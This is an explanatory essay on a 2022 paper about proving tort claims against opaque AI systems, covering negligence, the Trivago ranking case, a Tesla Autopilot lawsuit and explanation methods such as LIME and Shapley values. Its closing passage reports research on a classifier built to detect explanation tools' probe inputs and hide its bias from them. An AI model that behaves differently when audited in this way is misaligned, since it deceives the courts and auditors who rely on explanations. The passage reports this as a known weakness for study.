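# Fraser, Simcock and Snoswell on AI opacity and explainability in tort litigation

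## The paper and the problem of proof it addresses

*AI Opacity and Explainability in Tort Litigation* is a 2022 paper by Henry Fraser, Rhyle Simcock and Aaron Snoswell of Queensland University of Technology (QUT) in Australia. It is about the difficulty of proving a tort (civil wrong) claim in court for harm caused by an AI system when nobody can readily say why the system acted as it did. The paper appeared in the proceedings of the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, a cross-disciplinary computer science meeting held in Seoul that June. Fraser had nearly a decade's experience as a practising lawyer, according to QUT. Snoswell was a postdoctoral fellow in computational law, and Simcock was a doctoral student.

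Fraser, Simcock and Snoswell use "AI opacity" to mean the difficulty of determining how and why a complex AI system produces its outputs. Explainable AI (XAI) is the field that tries to reduce that difficulty, by building models that people can understand or by explaining a model's behaviour afterwards. According to Dela Cruz's (2022) summary for the authors' research centre, *Dr Aaron Snoswell and Dr Henry Fraser presenting at ACM FAccT 2022*, the paper's thesis is that explanations in tort litigation must fit the elements of the "cause of action", the specific facts that a claimant must prove to win. An accurate explanation can still be useless in court. For instance, a picture showing which pixels most influenced a car's vision system is not evidence of whether the manufacturer tested the car properly. The authors start from an Australian case about the hotel-booking site Trivago and match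 XAI methods to three kinds of claim: negligence, product liability for safety defects, and misleading conduct.

### What a claimant has to prove

The British Columbia Law Institute defines tort as the area of law that gives redress for non-contractual civil wrongs causing harm to people and property. The injured person sues, usually for money, and no prosecutor is involved. Negligence, the most widely used tort, has four elements. The defendant must have owed the claimant a duty to take reasonable care, and must have breached it by taking less care than a reasonable person in the same position would have. The breach must have caused the harm, which courts usually test by asking whether the harm would have happened "but for" the breach. Finally, the claimant must have suffered actual damage.

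The claimant normally has to prove every one of these elements on the balance of probabilities, meaning that the court must find each one more likely true than not. A claimant who proves three elements but leaves the fourth at even odds loses. The rule is much the same outside the common-law countries. In its case study of European liability law, *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (2023) states that EU claimants must normally prove both a fault and a causal link from the fault to the harm.

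Australian courts decide whether a developer has breached its duty of care by weighing the likelihood and seriousness of the harm against the burden of precautions and the usefulness of the activity, so a developer does not have to remove every risk. Snoswell, Fraser and Simcock (2022), in *When self-driving cars crash, who's responsible*, a companion article for general readers, contrasted this with the EU's draft AI regulation, which then required developers to reduce risks "as far as possible" regardless of cost. The same test records could be evidence of a breach under the European wording and of reasonable care under the Australian test.

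Product liability moves the inquiry from the maker's conduct to the product. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) traces the American version to the mid-twentieth century, when courts reduced or removed the need to prove a manufacturer's negligence because it was difficult to prove. The claimant still has to show that the product had a defect and that the defect caused the injury. In Australia, goods have a safety defect if they are less safe than people generally are entitled to expect. According to Selbst's *Negligence and AI's Human Users* (2020), American law recognises manufacturing defects (the item departs from its blueprint), design defects (the blueprint itself is bad) and failures to warn. Design defects bring back some of the difficulty of proving negligence, because one common test requires the claimant to show that a reasonable alternative design would have been safer. For a neural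 network, the claimant may have to prove how a model that nobody built would have behaved.

The claim for misleading conduct is statutory and, strictly speaking, not a tort, though Fraser, Simcock and Snoswell treat it alongside the others. Australian consumer law forbids businesses to mislead or deceive, or to behave in a way likely to do so. The claimant does not have to prove carelessness or intent. In a case about software, the claimant needs to compare what the company said its system did with what the system actually did. This is often easier to establish than why the system did it.

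### Where opacity gets in the way

"Opacity" covers several problems, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another. In 2016 Jenna Burrell, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, distinguished three sources of opacity: deliberate secrecy, technical illiteracy, and the complexity of machine learning itself. All three appear in the companion article as obstacles to litigation, but they do not all obstruct the same element of a claim.

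Secrecy mainly obstructs proof of breach. The evidence that a company took too little care is in the company's files: test results, reports of earlier incidents, engineers' warnings and records of the decision to release the product. Without those files, an injured pedestrian can prove that a car hit her but very little about how its maker behaved. Courts know how to deal with this obstacle better than the others. Discovery, which requires one party to disclose documents and data to the other, exists to overcome it, and Snoswell and colleagues point out that courts already have ways of balancing a manufacturer's commercial interests against the disclosure that a fair trial needs. Secrecy can also hamper proof of causation if only the maker holds the logs from the moment of the accident.

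Technical illiteracy means that most people, including most judges and lawyers, cannot read code or judge a statistical model. It also matters mainly for breach, because a court cannot decide whether a developer tested enough without knowing what competent developers do. The usual answer is expert evidence, and *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* suggests that experts can interpret models, datasets or documented explanations and testify about them. But the companion article acknowledges that this process "will likely be expensive", and a claim worth less than the expert's fee will probably never reach a court, even if it is strong.

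Complexity hinders proof of causation most of all. A deep neural network, the kind of model on which Tesla's Autopilot relies, consists of layers of numerical weights adjusted through training. It need not contain a line of code about braking for police cars that an expert could find and criticise. Even with full disclosure and an excellent witness, the court may therefore be unable to establish why the system arrived at a given result, because the developers themselves cannot be sure. The "but for" test adds to the difficulty by requiring the court to consider events that never happened, such as whether the car would have stopped if the company had trained it on more pictures of roadside emergencies or run one more round of tests. *Liability regimes in the age of AI* (2022), which works through cases of this sort, links the difficulty of meeting the burden of proof to opacity, unpredictability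 and what it calls a lack of causality in certain AI systems.

Duty and damage are easier to establish, at least when the harm is physical. A manufacturer plainly owes some duty to the people who use its product, and a broken leg is easy to show. Harm from a skewed ranking or a wrongly refused loan is harder to show, because the person affected may never learn that anything went wrong.

### Why the authors began with Tesla

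These questions were current in the spring of 2022. The companion article opens with an accident in Australia that March, in which a Tesla Model 3 in Autopilot mode hit a pedestrian and caused life-threatening injuries. The article describes this as the country's first serious accident involving a self-driving car. The term "self-driving" overstates what Autopilot does, since Tesla describes it as a driver-assistance system and warns drivers in writing to stay in control. In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration was investigating a series of crashes in which Teslas on Autopilot had run into emergency vehicles with flashing lights.

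One of those crashes had already led to a lawsuit. On 27 February 2021, five Texas police officers had stopped a car on the Eastex Freeway and were searching it for drugs. A Tesla Model X travelling at about 70 miles an hour struck the two police vehicles shielding the scene and pushed them into the officers. In September the officers sued Tesla for up to $20 million, half of it in punitive damages. According to their *Plaintiffs' Original Petition* (2021), Autopilot was on, the police lights were flashing, and the car did not detect the stationary vehicles or apply its emergency brakes.

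No court had tested the petition's allegations, but it still illustrates the problem of proof well. The officers could say what the car had failed to do, but they did not explain why. They pleaded the same failure as negligence, a failure to warn, a design defect and a manufacturing defect. Claimants often plead alternatives before discovery, when they cannot yet know which one the evidence will support. The manufacturing claim looks the weakest of the four, since a fault that recurs across a fleet for years suggests a flawed design more than a departure from the design.

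Causation was also difficult to prove. Police had arrested the Tesla's driver on suspicion of intoxication, and the officers also sued the restaurant that had served him. His drunkenness would not by itself defeat the claim against Tesla, because an accident can have more than one cause. But the officers would still have had to show that a properly designed system would have detected the police vehicles and stopped, or at least slowed down. To show that, someone would have to explain what the system did with the images from its cameras.

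Their position on breach was stronger. They listed twelve crashes between Teslas on Autopilot and emergency vehicles, including their own. Only the eight that came before theirs, the earliest in January 2018, could have put Tesla on notice. A court could find, without understanding the neural network, that a reasonable manufacturer would have reacted to that many similar crashes.

### The snail and the bottling plant

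Snoswell and colleagues argue that a maker can be at fault for something it did not foresee, and they draw on the most famous case in the law of negligence. In August 1928 May Donoghue drank ginger beer in a café in Paisley, Scotland, and the remains of a decomposed snail floated out of the bottle. The manufacturer's fault, they say, lies in an unsafe bottling process, and nobody expected him to predict or control the behaviour of snails. Likewise, they argue, AI developers may be unable to foresee everything their systems will do, but they can still reduce the risks and should be held accountable if their risk management, testing, audits and monitoring are not good enough.

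Donoghue's pleading supports this reading. According to the report of the House of Lords' *Donoghue v. Stevenson* (1932), she alleged that the manufacturer's "system of working" was defective. She said that he left washed bottles where snails could get at them, although snails and their trails were often seen there, and that he had no efficient inspection before the bottles were filled and sealed. She did not need to explain how the snail got into her bottle. She also alleged that the bottle's dark opaque glass was part of the fault, because the manufacturer had a duty to use clear glass so that inspection would work.

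The companion article wrongly says that the manufacturer "was found negligent", and the error matters for a paper about proof. The appeal concerned a preliminary objection that the claim would fail in law even if every alleged fact were true, and Lord Buckmaster noted in the House of Lords that the court had to accept Donoghue's allegations at this stage. By three votes to two, the judges held that a manufacturer in Stevenson's position owes the consumer a duty of care, but they made no finding about his plant. In a speech that the Supreme Court of Western Australia published as *Fundamental Errors in Donoghue v Stevenson?* (2014), the judge James Edelman said that the facts "probably never happened".

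*Mullen v Barr* shows what might have happened if *Donoghue* had gone to trial. Donoghue's own lawyers admitted that the two cases were indistinguishable. *Mullen* did go to evidence, and the claimants lost. According to Lord Hunter, one of the Scottish judges who sat in both cases, the actual ground was that they had not proved negligence. So *Donoghue* establishes that a claimant may base her case on the manufacturer's process, but she still has to find out what that process was and show that it fell short. The same is true when the product is software.

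### Selbst's objection

Two years before the paper, Andrew Selbst, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, had argued that AI strains negligence at a deeper level. Under any theory of negligence, nobody is negligent for harm that greater care could not have prevented. But people adopt AI tools for medicine or finance because the tools find patterns that people cannot see. A doctor who receives a surprising recommendation often cannot tell whether it is an error or an insight until the patient suffers, which makes the errors "functionally unforeseeable". On his account, the errors are then statistical certainties of the technology rather than the operator's fault, and injured people regularly go without compensation. Selbst doubted that courts would simply adapt, as they have to most new machines, because companies keep their systems secret and AI develops quickly. He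 thought legislation requiring interpretable and transparent AI might be the minimum needed.

The snail analogy answers part of this. It works for makers, whose process a court can examine, but Selbst's article is mainly about users. A court could also examine how a hospital chooses and checks its tools and trains its staff, but an individual doctor who followed a plausible recommendation remains hard to fault. The analogy is also imperfect for makers. A snail is a familiar contaminant with a familiar remedy, and an inspector can see it in a clear bottle. The companion article admits that nobody can test complex software for every bug in advance, so the hard question is how much testing is enough.

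Later scholars have developed this reply. Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, argues that American courts should ask whether the maker could foresee the category of harm, whatever the mechanism, and finds related views in the work of Gabriel Weil and Maarten Herbosch. He adds that developers should not benefit in court from opacity that results largely from their own choice to favour performance over interpretability. Donoghue's complaint about the dark glass was similar. The effect of Abungu's test depends heavily on how broadly courts define the category. Tesla could foresee "collisions with stationary emergency vehicles" by 2021. But "physical injury through malfunction", which is roughly the category Abungu proposes for autonomous agents, would cover almost any accident, so foreseeability would exclude very few claims at the duty stage. Abungu accepts this and relies instead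 on breach and proximate cause (the rule that limits liability to harms sufficiently connected with the breach) to exclude claims.

None of this proves causation, because showing that a company tested carelessly does not show that careful testing would have caught the failure that injured this claimant. When a snail is found in a bottle, the inference is easy because a plant open to snails is the obvious explanation. It can be harder with a neural network, and Fraser has since become more doubtful that technical methods can establish the link. In a later opinion article, *Using existing legal frameworks to ensure AI accountability*, he wrote that it is not possible to work backwards from accidents "to isolate discrete technical causes". He wants claimants to look instead at dangerous arrangements that people control, such as marketing a companion chatbot to users in poor mental health. This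 makes fault easier to identify, but a claimant must still connect the arrangement with the injury.

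## The Trivago case: explaining an algorithm in court

In 2022 Fraser and his co-authors were more hopeful about technical evidence. They started from the Trivago case, in which a court had already heard what Dela Cruz calls explainable AI evidence. The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), a consumer regulator, had accused the comparison website Trivago of misleading its users. According to the ACCC's *Trivago to pay $44.7 million in penalties for misleading consumers*, it sued in August 2018, won at trial in January 2020 and won on appeal that November. The penalty of A$44.7 million followed in April 2022, two months before the FAccT conference.

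Trivago collects offers for the same hotel from many booking sites. For each hotel, it displayed one offer, which the parties called the Top Position Offer, in large green type with a "View Deal" button. Consumers used Trivago for free, while booking sites paid it a fee each time a user clicked on one of their offers, whether or not the user booked. Each site decided how much to bid per click, and Trivago did not show an offer if the bid was below its minimum. Trivago's television advertisements promised viewers "the ideal hotel for the best price".

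### What the ACCC had to prove

At trial in *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Trivago N.V* (2020), Justice Moshinsky of the Federal Court of Australia had to decide what an ordinary consumer would understand from the website and the advertisements, and whether that understanding was wrong. Trivago had already admitted that its "best price" advertising misled some people, but it contested the ACCC's allegation that it had presented the green offer as either the cheapest available or better than the others in some other way.

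The judge found that consumers would read the page that way. This half of the claim did not require anyone to understand the algorithm. He relied on the page's colours, fonts and layout, and on Trivago's own records. Over 13 months, users had clicked on a top offer in about 20 million sessions but had seen the list of further deals in only 4.7 million.

The other half did depend on the algorithm. The ACCC had to show that in many cases the green offer was neither the cheapest nor better in any other respect, and it explained this by saying that Trivago favoured the booking sites that paid it more. The ACCC alleged that the algorithm gave "significant weighting" to the bids and that Trivago chose the top offer "primarily" by reference to them. On appeal, Trivago focused on the word "primarily". It argued that the experts on both sides had agreed that price was given the most weight, so the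 ACCC had failed to prove its own case.

In the Federal Court of Australia's *Trivago N.V. v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2020), the three appeal judges rejected the argument that the ACCC had to prove the rankings were based "primarily" on payment. The representation was false if many top offers were not the cheapest and had no other advantage. Rod Sims, then the ACCC's chair, had said the rankings were "based primarily" on payment when he announced the trial victory in *Trivago misled consumers about hotel room rates*, but the courts found only that the bids were "a very significant factor". That was much easier to prove, because a finding of "primarily" would have forced the judge to choose between two experts who measured influence differently.

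### Getting access to the algorithm

Unlike an injured person, the ACCC can compel companies to supply information before it sues. Trivago answered one of its notices in February 2018, six months before the case started. The nearest equivalent for a private claimant is preliminary discovery. Under the Federal Court Rules, a person who reasonably believes she may have a claim can ask the court to order the prospective defendant to produce relevant documents if, after making reasonable inquiries, she still lacks the information to decide whether to sue. A pedestrian hit by a car could probably satisfy that test.

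Once a case is under way, ordinary discovery applies. Snoswell and colleagues report that the court in Trivago combined it with safeguards for the company's intellectual property. Courts can also let named experts inspect source code under conditions that prevent leaks, for instance on a computer the owner controls. The experts in Trivago worked from source code, pseudocode (an outline of a program in near-ordinary language) and written descriptions. They also had Trivago's records of offers in four capital cities on 9 December 2017, 3 January 2018 and 5 April 2018.

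The ranking depended on numerical weights as well as code, so the experts needed both to explain it. The ACCC's expert, Victor Bajanov of the analytics firm Quantium, wrote his first report without certain weights that Trivago's expert, David Parkes of Harvard University, had.

The nine questions in Bajanov's letter of instructions gave the Federal Court a structure for all of the computer science evidence. He answered them in May 2019. Parkes responded in July, Bajanov replied in early August, and Parkes added a further report that the court's timetable had not provided for. They then conferred and wrote a joint report listing their agreements and disagreements on each question. At trial they gave evidence concurrently, one question at a time, with each making a short statement before counsel examined them. This narrowed the dispute considerably. Their main disagreement was over one question,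 the relative importance of the factors in the ranking.

Justice Moshinsky heard this evidence in closed court. But Trivago claimed confidentiality for only limited parts of the reports, and he wrote his reasons without disclosing those parts. Protecting Trivago's commercial interests kept very little from the public. The size of the minimum bid is still secret, but anyone can read the experts' figures and reasoning.

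### Price or payment

Trivago's algorithm gave every offer a composite score and put the highest-scoring one in the top position. The inputs included the price, the bid, and a "priority modifier" by which Trivago multiplied the bid. They also included figures for the hotel as a whole, such as its average past price and how often users had clicked on it.

Bajanov measured the influence of these inputs in two ways. He first reverse-engineered the formula, estimating the weights he lacked, and found that price influenced the score most, followed by the bid. Both experts later agreed that price had the largest effect on the score for the December and January dates, whether they used Bajanov's estimates or Trivago's real weights.

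But Bajanov thought the score was the wrong thing to explain. He compared the ranking to a 100-metre race, where age may account for much of the difference in people's times and still be a poor guide to who will win, because most of the runners are too slow to have any chance. So he trained a gradient boosting model, a common machine learning method, to predict from the records which offer would come top. This was a surrogate model, which imitates an opaque system so that people can study it. In this model the bid had more than half of the influence and price had almost none.

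Parkes called this use of the method "critically flawed". He took the real formula and weights, varied the inputs, and measured the effect on which offer won. By his measure, price had the largest effect on all three dates and the bid had the second largest.

| Method | What it measured | Price | Bid | Priority modifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bajanov's reverse-engineered formula | Influence on an offer's score | Ranked first | Ranked second | Outside the top three |
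| Bajanov's surrogate model | What explained the recorded winners | 0.7–1.0% | 52.9–59.2% | 8.7–18.3% |
| Parkes's test of the real formula | Effect of changing an input on the winner | 45.5–60.0% | 33.8–44.8% | 4.0–13.3% |

Both results can be right even though they look contradictory, as an invented example shows. Suppose five booking sites each offer a room at $200 but bid different amounts, and the highest bidder takes the top position. A model trained on many such records will learn to predict the winner from the bids alone, and will give price no importance because price never varies. But if we raise the winner's price to $240 and run the formula again, that offer can no longer win the top position, so price was decisive even though the model gave it no importance.

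Parkes thought something like this had happened on Trivago. The formula penalised high prices, so serious contenders charged similar prices and the bid worked as a tiebreaker. Justice Moshinsky accepted that many offers were close in price but doubted that "tiebreaker" was the right word where they were not. In about 11% of listings, the top offer cost over 10% more than the cheapest.

The judge did not have to decide whose method was better. The experts had agreed that each was valid for its own question, and he thought both answers might help. Even on Parkes's figures, the bid was the second most important factor and had at least a third of the influence.

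Trivago complained on appeal that the surrogate explained outcomes only in hindsight and took no account of the algorithm that had produced them. The Full Federal Court called this a distraction and said Trivago had given no cogent reason why a court could not infer how an algorithm worked from its results. Future claimants who cannot inspect a system will want to cite that passage, but its value is limited. Parkes himself had conceded that the bid best explained the choice when the top offer was not the cheapest, so the court never had to rest a contested finding on the surrogate alone.

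The experts agreed that Trivago had put a higher-priced offer above a cheaper one in 66.8% of listings. This was the most damaging figure, and anyone with the price records could have counted it without a model. But the figure makes the overcharging sound worse than it was. In 63.1% of listings the top offer was either the cheapest or within 1% of it, so the gap exceeded 1% in only about 37%. The count also included cheap offers that Trivago had filtered out and consumers never saw. As for why Trivago ranked more expensive offers first, the experts agreed that when the top offer was not the cheapest, its bid was higher than the cheapest offer's 95.9% of the time.

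*The Deceptive Algorithm in Court* (2020), a commentary by the technology lawyer Peter Leonard for the legal society SCL, argues that the judge relied on the results of test queries rather than an examination of how the algorithm worked. That is mostly right about price, although the data were Trivago's own records. It is less accurate about the rest of the ACCC's claim, which required showing that the more expensive top offers had no compensating advantage, such as free breakfast. On that point, the judge relied on the experts' agreement that the algorithm did not use such attributes, which they could establish only by looking at the list of inputs.

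### The landing page score

Trivago's best answer was that the bids carried information about quality. It argued that a booking site should be willing to pay more for a click if its offer is good enough to turn more clicks into bookings. Parkes tested this with his own searches of the website on three days in July and August 2019. He found 85 listings in which the top offer cost at least 1% more than the cheapest, and compared the two offers in each. They differed in something other than price in 87% of the listings, and the statistically significant differences favoured the top offer.

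Bajanov accepted the statistics but not the inference, because neither expert knew how booking sites decided on their bids. The judge agreed, and added that Parkes had not put a value on the extras, so nobody could tell whether they were worth the higher price.

Trivago's argument about the priority modifier failed because of a similar gap. The modifier depended heavily on a "landing page score", which Trivago had described to booking sites and to the ACCC as a measure of how well a booking site's web page served users. Neither expert had been able to analyse how Trivago calculated it. Parkes told the Federal Court that his conclusions were "contingent" on Trivago's descriptions being true. Trivago called none of its officers or employees to prove them, and Justice Moshinsky refused to assume that the score worked as described. He added that, in any case, a good web page did not make the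 hotel room itself any better.

The appeal judges observed that the algorithm's operation was "peculiarly within the knowledge of Trivago", and that the company had not given even Parkes everything he needed to analyse it fully. Trivago's chief data officer gave written evidence about the algorithm only at the penalty stage, after liability had been decided.

This part of the case should carry over well to negligence. A manufacturer that alone knows how its system works, and calls only outside experts, risks having its innocent explanation rejected. But the Full Federal Court stressed that the burden of proof had not moved. Trivago's failure to call its own engineers counted against its theory, but the ACCC already had enough agreed evidence to win. A claimant cannot fill a gap in her proof of causation just by pointing out that the manufacturer called no engineers.

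### From hotel prices to negligence

Snoswell and colleagues find the case encouraging because the ACCC's expert produced "compelling evidence" against Trivago's "best price" claim without full access to the system. That is fair, but Trivago had admitted that the "best price" advertising was misleading, and on the contested claim the judge took care to rest his finding on figures from Parkes, Trivago's expert, who had the weights. Partial access was enough partly because Parkes had more access and agreed with the ACCC's expert on so much.

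The case also took considerable effort. The two computer scientists wrote four reports between them before the joint one, and Parkes had substantial help from the consulting firm Keystone Strategy. Two economists, one of them a behavioural economist, also gave evidence. The trial lasted five days, the appeal two, and the penalty hearing another two. A regulator can justify this effort when the conduct affects millions of searches, but few injured people could.

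A negligence claimant would also need evidence that nobody gave in Trivago. The ACCC did not have to show that Trivago had been careless, so no expert explained how a careful company would have designed or tested a hotel ranking. Justice Moshinsky found that Trivago had designed its algorithm intentionally, but he made no finding about what its management had in mind. In a negligence trial, the dispute over breach would centre on the design process, and exact percentages for price and bid would not show what that process was.

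The analogy is weakest on causation. The ACCC could win on liability without identifying a customer who had been deceived, because conduct that is likely to mislead is enough. Harm became important only at the penalty stage, in the Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Trivago N.V. (No 2)* (2022), where the evidence was statistical. Trivago had no data identifying every click that led to a booking, or what amenities each offer included. The parties therefore estimated that consumers had paid about $37 million more than they would have paid for the cheapest offers. The judge deducted about 19% for cancellations, which left roughly $30 million. He then inferred that nearly all of these consumers would have chosen the cheapest offer had they known about it.

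That is "but for" reasoning applied to a whole population. It was enough for a penalty payable to the government, and no individual had to show that he had lost money. An individual might well persuade a court that he would have picked the cheaper room, since almost everyone would. He would still have to prove his own booking and show that the two rooms were comparable.

In Trivago, the alternative was the cheapest offer, and it was on record with its price. The officers who sued Tesla had no record of what a safer system would have done. Evidence that such a system would hit fewer stationary cars overall would not show whether it would have stopped for them.

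Trivago's algorithm was opaque mainly because Trivago kept it secret. Once the company disclosed the formula, both experts could list its inputs in plain English, and they broadly agreed on how it worked. The landing page score stayed obscure because Trivago did not explain it, though one informed employee might have been able to. Disclosure would help less with Autopilot's neural network, because a single camera pixel has no meaning comparable to "price" or "bid".

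## Which explanations help to prove fault and causation

Computer scientists have developed other tools for systems whose inputs are pixels. An invented accident can show how such tools would help a claim. A woman carrying a large open umbrella crosses a suburban road at dusk. The driver-assistance system of an approaching car scores each object ahead from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be a pedestrian, and the car brakes if the score is 0.5 or more. The woman scores 0.20, so the car does not brake. It hits her and breaks her leg, and she sues the developer for negligence.

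### Breach

Australian courts take their balancing test for breach from the High Court's 1980 decision in *Wyong Shire Council v Shirt*. Justice Mason wrote that a court should first decide whether a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have foreseen a risk of injury to people such as the claimant, and then weigh that risk against the precautions.

Judge Learned Hand had put a similar balancing test into algebra in the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), a case about an unattended barge that sank in New York Harbor. If P is the probability of an accident, L the loss it would cause and B the burden of adequate precautions, the defendant is liable if B is less than P × L. Suppose the developer has sold 100,000 cars, and each has a 1 in 50,000 chance of hitting someone whose umbrella confuses the system. That makes two expected accidents and, at $2 million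 each, an expected loss of $4 million. The developer was careless not to spend $500,000 on more training pictures of umbrellas, but could have refused to spend $10 million without being careless. The calculation is rarely this simple in real cases. For example, the retrained system might also brake for things that are not there, and the resulting rear-end collisions would count as part of the burden. Hand offered his formula tentatively and decided the case without numbers.

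An explanation of why the score was 0.20 supplies none of these quantities, and one missed pedestrian does not prove carelessness. To estimate the probability, the court needs test results, reports of near misses and perhaps the failure rate of the whole fleet. *A Vision on What Explanations of Autonomous Systems are of Interest*, by Buiten, Dennis and Schwammberger, includes that failure rate among the things courts may have to know. To judge the burden, the court needs engineering budgets and evidence of what competitors did. It would also want to know how many training images showed umbrellas, and whether anyone monitored the cars after their sale. Buiten and her co-authors note that IEEE P7001, an engineering standard on transparency, recommends giving litigants records of quality management, audits and risk assessments.

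But documents can omit important details. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) describes FST, a program for analysing DNA evidence. FST excluded some weakly informative data, which turned out to overstate the likelihood of guilt. Its documentation omitted this exclusion, and experts discovered it only by auditing the source code. Similarly, a car developer's test plan might list "pedestrians in poor light" even though nobody in the test set had an umbrella.

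### Causation

Under the *Civil Liability Act 2002* of New South Wales, the negligence must have been "a necessary condition" of the harm. The woman must therefore prove that the car would have braked in time if the developer had taken the precaution it neglected. An engineer investigating the accident, however, would usually start by asking why the system gave her such a low score.

Even if everyone agrees with the engineer that the umbrella hid her head and shoulders in bad light, the legal question is still open, because that explanation doesn't establish what a system trained on more examples of umbrellas would have done. Such a system might have scored her at 0.80 and stopped, scored her at 0.45 and driven on, or recognised her half a second before impact, too late to help.

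*Carroll Towing* shows how a court separates fault from causation. The barge *Anna C* broke loose from a pier, drifted into a tanker and sank after the tanker's propeller made a hole in it. The man in charge of the barge had been ashore for 21 hours. The Second Circuit held that his absence did not cause the collision, since the men who had adjusted the ropes would have ignored any protest from him. But his absence contributed to the sinking, because he would have found the leak and called two nearby tugs that had pumps. The barge's owner therefore lost part of its damages for the sinking and none for the collision. The court did not need to establish whether the ropes had slipped or snapped, and never did so.

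The closest equivalent for the umbrella accident is to replay it on a modified system. An expert would first load the version of the network that was in the car, replay the camera recording and check that the score is 0.20. She would then train a copy with the missing umbrella pictures added and everything else the same, and replay the recording to calculate whether the car would have stopped. Such evidence would help even on breach. Mondaq's *The Balancing Act* (2010), on a New South Wales appeal involving Kempsey Shire Council, reports that a claimant needs evidence that the proposed precaution would probably have succeeded.

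The developer may have updated or withdrawn the model by the time anyone asks for it. Pattinson, Tekkesinoglu and colleagues (2024), in *AI evidence and the future of motor vehicle accident disputes*, point to a partial remedy in the IEEE standard, which recommends that a car periodically save all its network's connection strengths to the crash recorder so that investigators can rebuild the network. Retraining also involves chance. As Cen and colleagues observe, nearly identical procedures can produce different systems, so one successful copy proves little. The expert might have to train 20 copies, using the developer's data and a great deal of computing power. Replaying the accident on the developer's next release would be easier, but a new release usually changes many things at once.

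If 17 of the 20 copies stop in time, the woman has a good argument. She could cite the High Court of Australia's *Strong v Woolworths Limited*, in which a shopper had slipped on a chip in an area that Woolworths did not regularly inspect. The chip could have fallen at any time between 8 a.m. and the shopper's accident at 12:30 p.m., and inspections every 20 minutes would have missed it only if it had fallen near the end of that period. The court held that it had probably fallen earlier, and the shopper won.

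Fleet-wide figures are a weaker basis for the same argument. Suppose the original system misses 40 out of 100 pedestrians with umbrellas and the retrained one misses 25. If the retrained system recognises everyone the original did, it also recognises 15 of the 40 people the original missed. The claimant is one of the 40, and on these figures alone she was probably not one of the 15. If the retrained system missed only 10, it would recognise 30 of the 40, and she would probably be one of them.

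A claim that the developer tested too little takes more steps to prove. The woman would have to show that a proper test would have exposed the problem, that the developer would have acted on the result, and that its fix would have worked. Records of how the developer responded to other bad results are the best evidence that it would have acted on this one.

### LIME, Shapley values, counterfactuals and prototypes

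The 2022 paper's reference list includes four standard explanation tools from 2016 to 2021. LIME, which Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin published in 2016, divides an image into patches, hides different combinations of them and records how the system's output changes. It then fits a weighted sum to the results, and the weights show which patches mattered most for that image.

Fraser, Simcock and Snoswell illustrate LIME with a well-known picture of a husky that an AI system mistook for a wolf. LIME revealed that the system had relied on the snow in the background. The example is artificial, because the researchers who ran the experiment had deliberately trained the system on pictures in which the wolves stood in snow and the huskies did not. They therefore knew the right answer beforehand, which nobody does after a car accident. Still, among 27 graduate students, the number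 who mentioned the snow as a possible factor rose from 12 to 25 after they saw the explanations.

In the umbrella accident, LIME might show that the umbrella lowered the score. But covering the umbrella with a grey patch does not reveal the woman's head, so the result does not reliably show how the system would have scored her without the umbrella.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. For an AI system, the players are the inputs. The value of input i is

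φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where n is the number of inputs, v is the system's score when only certain inputs are present, and the sum covers every set S of the other inputs. In words, one adds the inputs in every possible order and averages the change that input i makes.

With two inputs, this is easy to do by hand. Suppose the system would score the woman at 0.95 in daylight without an umbrella, 0.70 at dusk without one, 0.65 in daylight with one, and 0.20 at dusk with one.

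- Dusk: ½ × [(0.70 − 0.95) + (0.20 − 0.65)] = −0.35
- Umbrella: ½ × [(0.65 − 0.95) + (0.20 − 0.70)] = −0.40

Together they account for the whole fall from 0.95 to 0.20. The developer's expert could object that daylight is the wrong comparison, since the woman was crossing at dusk. If we start from dusk without an umbrella, the umbrella accounts for the entire fall of 0.50 and the light for none of it. The court would then face two sets of correct percentages, as it did in Trivago.

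A counterfactual explanation identifies a change to the input that would have changed the output. Without the umbrella, the score would have been 0.70, and in daylight it would have been 0.65. Either change would have made the car brake. These explanations change the pedestrian or the light, whereas the "but for" test requires a change in what the developer did. The two are similar enough that a court could easily confuse them. Buiten and colleagues add that current techniques do not satisfactorily distinguish causation from correlation. Umbrellas tend to appear with rain, so the real problem might have been the wet road.

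Prototype methods only work if the developer designs the system for them from the start. The network classifies an image by comparing parts of it with stored examples from its training, and an expert can display the closest matches. If the closest match to the woman was a café parasol, her lawyers would have good reason to ask how many pedestrians with umbrellas the training data contained. But the judge should be cautious about the pictures, because the network may have matched two images for some reason other than the resemblance a person sees.

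| Evidence | Use for breach | Use for causation | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Suggests which data and tests to request in discovery | Suggests what lowered the score | Whether a careful developer would have found the problem |
| Shapley values | Suggest which combinations of conditions to ask about | Divide the fall in the score among conditions | Whether a better system would have scored her higher |
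| Counterfactual explanation | Shows how ordinary a scene defeats the system | Shows that the car would have braked in a different scene | Whether a better system would have braked in this one |
| Prototypes | Point to gaps in the training data | Suggest what the system matched her to | Whether filling the gap would have helped |
| Development and fleet records | Show what the developer knew, tested and spent | Show how it would have reacted to a bad test result | Whether its fix would have worked here |
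| Rerun on a modified system | Shows that the precaution was feasible | Shows whether the car would probably have stopped | Whether reasonable care required the precaution |

### How far a court can trust an explanation

Pattinson and colleagues liken methods such as LIME to hearsay because they estimate a system's reasons after the event, from its inputs and outputs. The comparison is a little harsh, since an opposing expert with access to the system can repeat the calculation, whereas nobody can cross-examine an absent witness. Their stronger objection is practical. If the system is unique, the claimant may not find anyone outside the company who understands it well enough to challenge the company's explanation. English courts also presume that a computer was working properly unless someone produces evidence to the contrary. Pattinson and colleagues cite the Post Office scandal, in which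 the faulty Horizon system produced false evidence against sub-postmasters.

A developer could also design a system so that explanations of it look good. In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues built a deliberately racist classifier that looked harmless when explained with either LIME or SHAP, a popular tool based on Shapley values. Both tools test a system with artificial inputs, which the classifier detected and gave unbiased answers to. Even without deceit, many explanations can fit the same outputs, and Cen and colleagues point out that only some would matter to liability.

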